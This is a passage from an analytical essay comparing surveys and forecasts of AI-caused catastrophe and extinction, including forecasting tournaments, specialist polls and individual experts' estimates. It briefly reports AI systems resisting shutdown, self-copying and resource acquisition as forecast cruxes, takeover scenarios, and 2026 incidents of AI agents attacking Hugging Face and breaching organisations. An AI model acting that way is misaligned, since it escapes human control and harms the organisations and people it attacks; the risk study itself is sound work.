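Most of the disagreement is over whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all. The experts' median for catastrophe is nearly six times the superforecasters'. Once a tenth of humanity has died, though, the two groups seem to have similar ideas about what comes next. Dividing extinction by catastrophe gives a chance of about 18 percent for the superforecasters and 25 percent for the experts that a catastrophe ends in extinction. (Dividing medians like this is only a rough guide, since different people may sit at the middle of each list.)

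Superforecasters put nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4 percent, almost twice their figure for AI, but nuclear extinction at only 0.074 percent. The same division implies that they think a nuclear war that kills hundreds of millions would nearly always leave survivors, while an AI disaster of that size might well not.

The groups also disagree about risks other than AI. The experts' median estimates for risk from all causes by 2100 were 20 percent for catastrophe and 6 percent for extinction, compared with 9 and 1 percent for the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so a person's answer about AI partly reflects how dangerous they think the world is in general. Still, the groups were furthest apart on AI in percentage points.

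The teams' rationales contain most of the arguments on both sides. Sceptical forecasters argued that killing everyone would be logistically difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would have little reason to spend resources hunting them down while everyone else fought back. They also expected regulators to keep AI away from critical systems. Worried forecasters replied that AI systems would get control of critical systems because that would be much more efficient, that a system could resist being switched off or use up resources people need, and that it may need to succeed only once. They listed engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains among the possible means. Both sides also argued about timing, and whether recent progress would continue or the field needed new breakthroughs.

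In a follow-up survey, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. AGI here meant cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the economy as deeply. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent (among those who took this survey) to 1 percent, and the AI experts' from 2 to 6 percent. Hadshar reports that superforecasters "more than quadruple" their forecasts on this assumption. But the follow-up question, as the post quotes it, was about human extinction and didn't name AI as the cause. The superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1 percent, so some of the apparent increase could come from the change of question.

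Superforecasters considered AI important despite the low probabilities they gave. When the institute asked superforecasters and experts how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Do the best predictors give the best forecasts?

The participants who scored highest at predicting others gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088 percent. Among the top fifth of AI experts, it was 0.24 percent, which is below the median superforecaster's 0.38 percent. If people who are better at predicting others are also better at predicting world events, this is evidence that the risk is low.

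The evidence from reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' forecasts, is weak, however. The top fifth of AI experts was five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while both groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may know their friends' opinions. A person who shares the opinion of a large, sceptical group also has an advantage in predicting that group, whether or not it is right. Nobody has shown that reciprocal scores track accuracy for forecasts this far ahead.

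### Months of argument moved almost nobody

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, few people changed their minds during the tournament, even among the most active participants and despite the prizes for persuasion. The participants who were most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, but after months of argument they still disagreed about the rest of the century.

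Several participants blamed the format. One described a team of about a dozen people, mostly anonymous, with hastily written notes. Replies often took more than a week, and by then this participant had forgotten the original reasoning. Another wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements, because long comment threads seemed a poor way to change anyone's mind.

The participants may also have known too little about the subject. In *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested that many of them had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months wasn't long enough to absorb them while working on a dozen other questions. A participant who commented on the blog complained instead that most of the worried camp had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and hadn't engaged with serious critics of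 their position.

### Eight weeks on a single question

The institute ran a second experiment that addressed many of these complaints. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to work on one question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The worried group were domain experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. Because the institute chose people who strongly disagreed, neither group's median is an estimate of what experts or forecasters in general believe.

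The definition of existential catastrophe was strict, covering only extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Unlike ESPAI's question, it left out disempowerment without such a collapse.

For eight weeks participants read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on this and the worried group 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The sceptics' arguments contributed little to that fall. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4.

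Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap, and different expectations about the next few years don't seem to either. Participants looked for cruxes, questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's views about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if testers found this, and the worried group would become less worried if they didn't.

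In the median pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, forecasts differed by 22.7 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer to this question would narrow the gap to about 21.5 points on average, leaving roughly 95 percent of it.

The answer to a single question could still change one person's forecast substantially. To illustrate how informative the better questions were, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a worried participant who puts the risk at 25 percent. She sees a 20 percent chance of an answer that would lower her estimate to 6.2 percent, and any other answer would raise it to 29.7 percent. But questions that changed one group's forecasts often didn't change the other's. The worried group cared most about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Sceptics cared most about new lethal technologies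 and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power.

The long-term forecasts explain more of the disagreement. Both groups expected AI to surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the worried group. If only such AI could cause the catastrophe, their forecasts imply that the risk once it arrives is about 0.13 percent for the sceptics and about 23 percent for the worried group. The groups therefore disagree about what would happen after such AI arrives. Rosenberg and colleagues list four main differences: how long AI will take to go far beyond humans in every relevant domain, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain hard even for advanced AI, and how well society will respond.

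The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were close. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, to at least one of a set of bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. These outcomes are broader than existential catastrophe, so the 30 percent doesn't mean that the sceptics expect the same disaster at a later date. Still, their forecasts don't support the view that AI is harmless. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

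In making these forecasts, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from the observation that less intelligent species have often fared badly when a more intelligent one arrived; humans, for example, wiped out large mammals on most continents. Data from the next four years can't do much to settle which starting point is right.

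Another strong crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people would take such a shift as a sign of surprising new evidence, though simple deference to peers is also possible. Either way, the 11 answers in each group are less independent than they look.

### What a larger panel says about slow and rapid progress

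In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members it surveys repeatedly. The panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. In the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked for the probability of an AI-related global catastrophe, defined as in XPT.

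Panellists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gave separate forecasts for different speeds of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the risk in the slow scenario at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. In the rapid scenario, the figures were 1, 5 and 10 percent.

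LEAP's 10 percent and ESPAI's 10 percent from December 2024 measure different things. LEAP's figure assumes rapid progress by 2030, stops at 2100, and includes many disasters from which the survivors would recover, whereas ESPAI's question has no date and counts permanent disempowerment. LEAP's figure also isn't comparable with XPT's 0.38 or 3 percent for extinction, since the AI experts in XPT rated catastrophe four times as likely as extinction.

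XPT's 12 percent for AI-caused catastrophe is a better comparison because it uses the same threshold and end date. LEAP's median expert gave a lower figure even for the rapid scenario. That probably doesn't mean experts have become less worried since 2022, because the panels are so different. XPT's figure came from 30 AI experts who had volunteered for a tournament on existential risk, while LEAP's experts include many economists and policy specialists.

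The institute describes the difference between the two scenarios as a fivefold increase in risk, but this doesn't mean that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths. Karger and colleagues explain why such comparisons mislead, using mask mandates as their example. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still predict more COVID-19 deaths in a world with a mandate, because governments are more likely to impose one when many people are dying. Similarly, a LEAP expert may imagine the rapid world as one where companies race and governments stand aside, and some of her 10 percent would then come from the racing rather than the speed of progress. The institute claims only that the scenarios partially identify the extra risk from rapid progress. In their written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that speed itself does harm by leaving policy and society less time to adapt.

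Dangers other than AI also rise in the rapid scenario, or at least look substantial beside it. The median expert in that scenario put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was roughly 30 percent.

The institute's summary gives median forecasts of catastrophe only for the experts, so it doesn't show whether the old gap between them and the superforecasters has closed. It does give all three groups' forecasts for a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster thought this 70 percent likely, the median expert 62 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. So superforecasters do expect serious AI accidents and attacks, and in 2022 at least, their doubts were about disasters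 millions of times larger.

Panellists answered before a series of AI security incidents that came to light from July 2026. In its August 2026 *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI found that a swarm of its agents had likely attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. The sceptics of 2023 had wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated before worrying more, so LEAP's later waves should give some idea of whether forecasters with similar views respond to demonstrations.

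### When a forecast of votes became a probability

To get a single figure for catastrophe from the ninth wave, a reader needs to know how likely the slow and rapid scenarios are. LEAP's first report seemed to provide those probabilities. In it, the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23 percent chance and slow progress 28 percent.

The institute, however, had asked panellists to predict what percentage of the LEAP panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. It hadn't asked how likely each scenario was. Like reciprocal scoring, this makes a vague question answerable by asking what other people will say. The answer is an expected share of votes rather than a chance of winning. A candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55 percent of the vote, for example, may be almost certain to win.

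The average share of a panel that an expert expects to call AI progress rapid is not enough to work out how likely she thinks "rapid" is to win the vote. Suppose one expert is confident that AI in 2030 will be a mixed picture and that 23 percent of the panel will call it rapid. She gives "rapid" almost no chance of winning. A second expert sees a 23 percent chance of progress so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to. The second expert's average predicted share is also 23 percent, but that expert gives "rapid" a 23 percent chance of winning.

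The original wording was also flawed because it omitted that panellists would choose the scenario that fits best. A world could fit the rapid scenario better than the others without containing everything in that scenario's description, which included AI systems that write prize-worthy novels and independently develop new cures for cancer.

Readers pointed out both problems in November 2025, and the institute corrected the report. It now says that the average expert thinks 23 percent of LEAP panellists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

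Under the old wording, a reader could have weighted the ninth wave's catastrophe medians by the two shares, assigned the remaining 49 percent to a middle scenario with a risk between 2 and 10 percent, and calculated an overall risk of between 4 and 8 percent by 2100. The corrected wording provides no basis for those weights. An expert who held the median view in both scenarios, and an intermediate view of anything in between, would have to put the overall risk somewhere from 2 to 10 percent, depending on how fast she expects AI to progress.

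## What AI-safety specialists, other risk experts and social scientists say

People who work on existential risk for a living give much higher figures than the forecasters or the median machine-learning researcher. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent.

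The lowest of the 59 answers was 5 percent, the same as the median among machine-learning researchers in 2023. The highest was 95 percent. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14 to 50 percent, and nine people answered 70 percent or more.

The question didn't mention AI. Most attendees probably had AI in mind, since the rest of the survey was largely about it, and those who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give slightly higher estimates. But one respondent wrote that most of their probability came from the knock-on effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Reporting the 25 percent as a risk from AI therefore overstates that risk by an unknown, perhaps small, amount.

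The attendees also had no shared idea of disempowerment, despite having thought about the subject for years. One put the chance of extinction below 10 percent and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone.

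A critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared an outlook, given them memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then polled them. He guessed that the circle accounted for about 30 percent of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. One of the organisers accepted that the group was selected, but thought many attendees had answered before reading the memos. A second critic thought a gathering like this could underrepresent groups such as academic machine-learning researchers, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. More academics would probably lower the median, while more people from the other two groups would raise it, so it isn't obvious which way a broader guest list would have moved it.

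### Three earlier surveys

Surveys of specialists go back at least to 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an informal poll at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks that July, in which participants gave their "best guess" at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median was 5 percent for extinction caused by superintelligent AI and 19 percent for extinction from any cause. The respondents were mainly academics who studied a range of dangers, so the poll reflects other risk experts as much as AI specialists. The AI question covered only extinction before 2100, so the 5 percent is not directly comparable with the later researchers' median, though the figures match.

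In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed people closer to the technical problem. According to *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, he sent the survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He also asked contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university centres, in Oxford and Berkeley, to pass it to colleagues who worked on long-term questions about AI. Forty-four people answered, and none gave DeepMind as their employer.

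For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), Bensinger asked two questions about how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The first asked about this happening because humanity hadn't done enough technical safety research, and the second because AI systems hadn't done what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20 and 30 percent, and the means were about 30 and 40 percent. The outcome resembles existential catastrophe, but respondents could also count a future in which everyone lives comfortably and humanity achieves only a small part of what it might have.

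Answers to the second question varied greatly between organisations. MIRI respondents had a median of 70 percent and a mean of 80, while OpenAI respondents had a median of 26 and a mean of about 21. Among respondents who named an employer other than MIRI, the median was 26 percent. MIRI's staff therefore have little effect on the overall median of 30, though they raise the mean a good deal.

A different team had surveyed a similar but broader group in August 2020 and got much lower estimates. It contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Their median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time was 10 percent, and their mean was 23 percent. For the next fifty years, the median was 5 percent and the mean was 12 percent.

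The 2020 question included harm from the misuse of AI as well as from systems that behave in unintended ways, so on wording alone its median should have been higher than Bensinger's 30 percent. It was 10 percent, and several other differences between the surveys could explain the gap. Only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer in 2020 worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. The 2020 survey also listed fourteen possible answers below 10 percent and only two above 90, which may have made low answers seem normal. Some of Bensinger's respondents had been following an online discussion in which he defended high estimates. With samples of 44 and 75, chance could have contributed too. Two surveys of AI-safety researchers within a year therefore produced medians of 10 and 30 percent, and either could be cited as the field's view.

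### Individual estimates

Public estimates by well-known individuals range from near zero (the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun) to near certainty (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Many of the estimates in between cover different outcomes or periods.

| Person | Date | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord, philosopher | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | By 2120 | About 10% |
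| Buck Shlegeris, AI-safety researcher | 2026 | AI takeover | Ten years | About 35% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | A decade | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, to the BBC | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | A decade | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Geoffrey Hinton, to the Guardian | October 2026 | Extinction caused by AI | The coming decades | 10–20% |

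Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment research. He posted his estimate on X on 9 September 2026, the day after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes him as adding that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* points out that this was his personal view, not Anthropic's. Hubinger considers the risk from today's models low, but worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves.

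Hinton's BBC figure was a reply to Hubinger's. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), the presenter asked him whether he believed the chance was greater than 10 percent, so he was judging a number someone else had put to him. He didn't go as far as agreeing that it was greater, but NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he thought it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1 percent.

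A month later he told the Guardian that the chance of AI causing extinction over the coming decades was 10 to 20 percent, according to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*. Taken literally, the two statements would mean that at least half of the danger falls in the next ten years, but Hinton probably doesn't intend them to be that precise. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that the number had no basis in science or research, Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything, only trying to convey that something extremely serious might happen. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10 percent chance of rolling over. He had earlier told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", as International Business Times reports.

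Shlegeris and Hubinger may see similar risks of extinction, even though Shlegeris's 35 percent looks far more alarming, because his figure is for an AI takeover, which needn't kill everyone. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI-safety researcher, guesses that if AI takes over, there is about a 25 percent chance of human extinction within the following 300 years, and Shlegeris says he mostly agrees with Greenblatt's estimates. Multiplying 35 percent by 25 percent gives about a 9 percent chance of a takeover in the next ten years that eventually ends in extinction.

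The figures given by Hinton, Hubinger, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky are for different claims, although International Business Times describes them as "different numbers on the same claim". Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent is for a civilisation-scale catastrophe, which people might survive and recover from. Yudkowsky is nearly certain that everyone will die if someone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Someone who agreed with him but expected governments to stop anyone from building it could still give a low overall estimate.

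Some specialists now warn of the risk without giving numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Such a loss of control would permanently disempower humanity but might not kill anyone.

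Public statements are a poor sample of specialist opinion because people choose whether to speak. Bensinger suspected in 2021 that pessimists kept quiet, arguing that someone who calls a risk unlikely but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a crank. Coxon made a similar complaint in 2026, saying that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. If this reticence were the main influence, anonymous surveys should produce higher estimates than signed statements. Bensinger's survey did, but the anonymous surveys of 2008 and 2020 produced lower estimates than his.

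### The Delphi study of 272 experts

The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, drew on a wider group of 272 people from 37 countries. Each had worked on AI risk or governance for at least two years or had published at least three substantial pieces on it. Only nine worked at frontier AI companies.

In a Delphi study, experts answer alone, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The anonymity should keep people from agreeing with the most famous person on the panel just because of who they are, and the repetition lets anyone who misread a question correct the mistake. This panel answered in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

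Panellists divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each kind of risk they felt qualified to judge. Catastrophic harm included a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage that is harder to measure, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm above 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. AI systems with dangerous capabilities came highest, at an average of 21.5 percent, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0 and the centralisation of power at 18.0. If organisations and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, only five stayed above 10 percent, though all 24 stayed above 5.

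None of these figures is an estimate of the chance of extinction. Extinction would count as catastrophic, so an expert who puts the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 20 percent could consistently put the chance of extinction from the same source anywhere from zero to 20 percent. It could be zero if, for example, she was thinking only of cyberattacks that cost $150 billion and kill no one.

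The 18 figures also can't be combined into a single risk, because the panel didn't estimate how far the risks overlap. If each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, and 10 percent if they all described the same possible event. Some clearly do overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon would fit under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

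The published figures are also means, so a minority of very worried experts can raise them, and the panellists disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. The research team acknowledges that volunteers for such a study may be more worried than other experts. Each risk was judged only by people who claimed to know about it, and they may be especially worried about their own subject.

### Social scientists

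Economists and political scientists would be good people to ask about several of these dangers, but neither of the two large mixed panels reports social scientists' views separately, including their views on how likely extinction is. The Forecasting Research Institute's published LEAP medians for catastrophe combine economists and policy specialists with the panel's other experts. The Delphi team lists its panellists' regions, types of employer and areas of risk expertise, but not their academic disciplines.

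The Delphi results contain a rough substitute, because the panellists who rated each risk had claimed expertise in it. Sixty-eight claimed expertise in competition between AI developers or states, and 80 in the centralisation of power. The panellists who rated these risks put the chance of catastrophe at an average of 16.6 and 18.0 percent, respectively. The average was about 17 percent for AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, a more technical subject in which 125 panellists claimed expertise. People who say they understand the politics of AI thus seem about as worried as those who say they understand its technical failures.

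This is weak evidence about social scientists, though. Panellists chose their own areas, on average more than eight of the 24, so many who rated competition between states must also have rated technical risks. Some of them are presumably computer scientists. The panellists were also recruited for their work on AI risk, so we can infer little from their answers about economists who study trade or wages and have never considered the subject.

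In the summit survey, attendees chose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. The most popular were advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy. Only 15 percent chose technical AI-safety research, which came tenth of 14 options. The question was about additional resources, so the answers don't mean that technical work is unimportant. But if specialists think that much of the remaining work is political, their estimates of the overall risk must depend partly on guesses about voters, regulators and rival governments, where they have no special expertise.

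### How people come to work on a risk

The tendency of worried people to make a career of AI risk could by itself produce a large gap between specialists and everyone else.

Suppose that 10,000 graduates hear about AI risk for the first time. After an evening's thought, 7,000 put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent, 2,500 at 10 percent and 500 at 40 percent. One in a thousand of the first group goes to work on the problem, one in a hundred of the second and one in ten of the third. The new field then has 7 people who say 1 percent, 25 who say 10 percent and 50 who say 40 percent. Its median estimate is 40 percent, compared with 1 percent among all the graduates, even though no one has learned anything since that first evening.

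Selection can also lower a group's estimates if worried people leave the group or never join it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* raises this possibility about the machine-learning researchers in ESPAI. When Coxon resigned in September 2026, the companies' staff became very slightly less worried on average, though no one who stayed had changed their mind. Sceptics can also opt out of surveys. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he had declined to take part in ESPAI after reading its questions, many of which he thought assumed the views of people who fear an AI catastrophe.

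The audience at the Harvard event in March 2026 is an extreme case of selection. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke there about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after the talk. Before Soares spoke, their median answer for the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was already in the 40 to 60 percent band. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers.

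Another question in the same survey allows a cleaner comparison because three groups were asked it in identical words. Before the talk, 93 percent of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters polled in July 2023 and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. Opinion may have changed between surveys, but selection is the obvious explanation for much of the 53-point gap between the audience and the undergraduates, who were at or near the same university.

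Specialists can reasonably reply that studying a risk can raise a person's estimate of it for good reasons. An engineer who was never especially anxious may worry more about old bridges than the people who drive across them, because she has inspected them and seen the rust. Similarly, someone who spends five years trying to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals they are given, and finds that it keeps going wrong, has learned something that ought to change her estimate. Discounting her view because she chose the field would mean ignoring what she learned there.

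The Harvard results offer a little evidence on whether learning has this effect. After the event, the audience's median rose to the 60–80 percent band. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, with an average rise of 12 percentage points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none went up and two went down. So newcomers do become more worried when they hear the arguments, at least when an advocate presents them for an hour. This doesn't show that their worry was justified, since a skilled sceptic might have moved them the other way. Soares is also a co-author of the study, although his partner in the discussion, Greg Kestin, put counterarguments to him on stage.

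Before the talk, people who already knew a lot about AI risk gave no higher estimates than newcomers did. This seems to count against the idea that studying AI risk raises people's estimates, but it could be another selection effect. A newcomer who attends a talk about a book with that title is probably already worried, while an expert might attend out of professional interest.

The best way to test whether studying the arguments changes people's estimates would be to follow people who weren't drawn to the subject by worry. The closest example is the group of sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 experiment, whose median barely changed in eight weeks. But the institute had picked them for their scepticism, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade. To separate the effect of learning from the effect of selection, researchers would have to record students' estimates before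 they choose a career and ask them again years later, including those who looked into AI risk and left the field.

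## How the question and the averaging method change the number

To test whether the wording of a question changes people's estimates, a survey can give different wordings to randomly chosen groups. Large random groups should hold much the same beliefs, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference. The ESPAI team has tested its direct question about extinction this way since 2022.

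### Three versions of the direct question

Each respondent got one of three wordings of the question: general, control or 100-year. The control wording names "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause, and the 100-year wording adds a deadline to the general one.

| Question | 2022 | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 answers) | median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321) | median 10%, mean 18.3% |
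| Control | median 10%, mean 20.5% (162) | median 10%, mean 19.4% (661) | – |
| 100-year | not asked | median 5%, mean 14.4% (655) | – |

Grace and colleagues report the figures for 2022 and 2023, and Portfolio reports those for 2024. Portfolio gives separate results only for the general question, plus a mean of 18.2 percent for all three questions together. If half of those answers were to the general question, as in 2023, the other two questions had a combined mean of about 18.1 percent, up from 16.9. The rise in 2024 therefore wasn't confined to the general wording.

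Limiting the question to the next 100 years lowered the estimates slightly, as it should. In 2023, 41 percent of those who got the 100-year question gave at least a 10 percent chance, compared with 47 percent for the general question. The ratio of the two means suggests that researchers place about nine-tenths of the risk within those 100 years.

All three questions combine extinction with disempowerment. AI Impacts acknowledges that literal extinction may make up only a small part of the probability respondents give, because some wrote comments about other outcomes and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. Dropping disempowerment from the question might change the answers more than adding a deadline did, but no ESPAI wave has included such a question.

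### A part that looks likelier than the whole

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Someone could also use a perfectly obedient system to design a virus. The outcome in the control question is therefore a special case of the one in the general question and can't be more likely. A person who answered 10 percent to the control question and 5 percent to the general one would contradict herself.

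No respondent gave inconsistent answers to the two questions, because nobody saw both. But the groups were random samples of the same population, so if both medians describe what that population believes, its beliefs are incoherent.

Katja Grace has suggested that the medians differ because different people answered the two questions and the median happened to be close to the divide between 5 and 10 percent. The 2023 data fit this fairly well. Of those who got the control question, 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance, compared with 47 percent of those who got the general one. If the wording made no difference and the true share was 48.5 percent, a sample the size of the control group would still have a median of 10 percent about one time in five.

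Her explanation works less well for the means. The control question's mean was 4.8 points higher in 2022 and 3.2 points higher in 2023. With samples as large as those of 2023, chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in a hundred surveys, so the wording probably has some effect of its own.

A specific story may seem more likely than a general category because it is easier to imagine. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which one group judged the likelihood of a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than a thousand people. Another group judged the likelihood of an earthquake in California causing such a flood, and gave higher estimates. Respondents may also have read the question about control as "how likely is extinction if humans can't control advanced AI?" A high answer to that is consistent with a low answer to the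 general question, but it isn't an estimate of the overall risk.

AI Impacts argues that the question versions support each other. If one random group puts the chance of the outcome within a century at 5 percent or more, and another puts the chance of it through loss of control at 5 percent or more, then researchers as a whole must put the overall chance at 5 percent or more. This holds for 5 percent, since every version had a median at least that high. But the same reasoning applied to the control question's 2023 median would mean that researchers put the overall chance at 10 percent or more, when those who answered the general question that year had a median of 5 percent.

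The question about five long-run outcomes of HLMI shows a larger effect. Its mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9 percent in 2023, compared with 16.2 percent for the general question. If anything, the five-outcome question should have the higher mean, because it assumes HLMI and covers other disasters too. But respondents had to make their five answers add up to 100, so every point they gave to disaster came out of another outcome, while the general question brought only disaster to mind.

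The two questions have the same median answer, 5 percent, but their mean answers are far apart. Grace and colleagues consider the answers close, and suggest that most people who gave weight to "extremely bad" outcomes had extinction or disempowerment in mind.

### How forty people could have doubled the median

The jump in the median from 5 to 10 percent comes largely from people's preference for round numbers. Grace and colleagues list the 2023 medians for the five outcomes in seven overlapping subgroups, such as academics, industry researchers and people who studied in Asia. Of these 35 medians, 32 are multiples of 5, and the median for "extremely bad" is exactly 5 in every subgroup. The natural answers below 5 percent are 1 and 0.

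In 2023, about 620 of the 1,321 people who answered the general question gave 10 percent or more. If another 40 or so had written 10 percent instead of 5, the median would have doubled, while the mean would have risen by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Something similar happened in December 2024. The share of answers at 10 percent or more rose only from 47 to 51 percent when all three questions are pooled in both years.

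We can estimate how much of the jump is due to rounding by assuming that answers were spread smoothly instead of clustering at round numbers. In 2023, the middle half of the answers to the general question spanned 19 points, almost certainly from 1 to 20 percent, and 53 percent of the answers were below 10. A smooth spread between 1 and 10 would put the median at about 8 or 9 percent. In December 2024, 49 percent of the pooled answers were below 10 and 74 percent were below 25, so a smooth spread would put the median between 10 and 11 percent. The median would then have risen by about 1.5 to 2.5 points instead of 5, so on this estimate rounding accounts for roughly half to two-thirds of the published rise.

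The rest seems to be a real change in the answers. A four-point shift among this many respondents is hard to explain by sampling error, and the mean for the general question also rose, by 2.1 points. But individual researchers may not have changed their minds. In 2023, the median answer to the direct questions was 10 percent among respondents who had studied in Asia and 5 percent among those who had studied in Europe or North America. If the 2024 sample contained more people who had studied in Asia, that alone could have raised the overall median.

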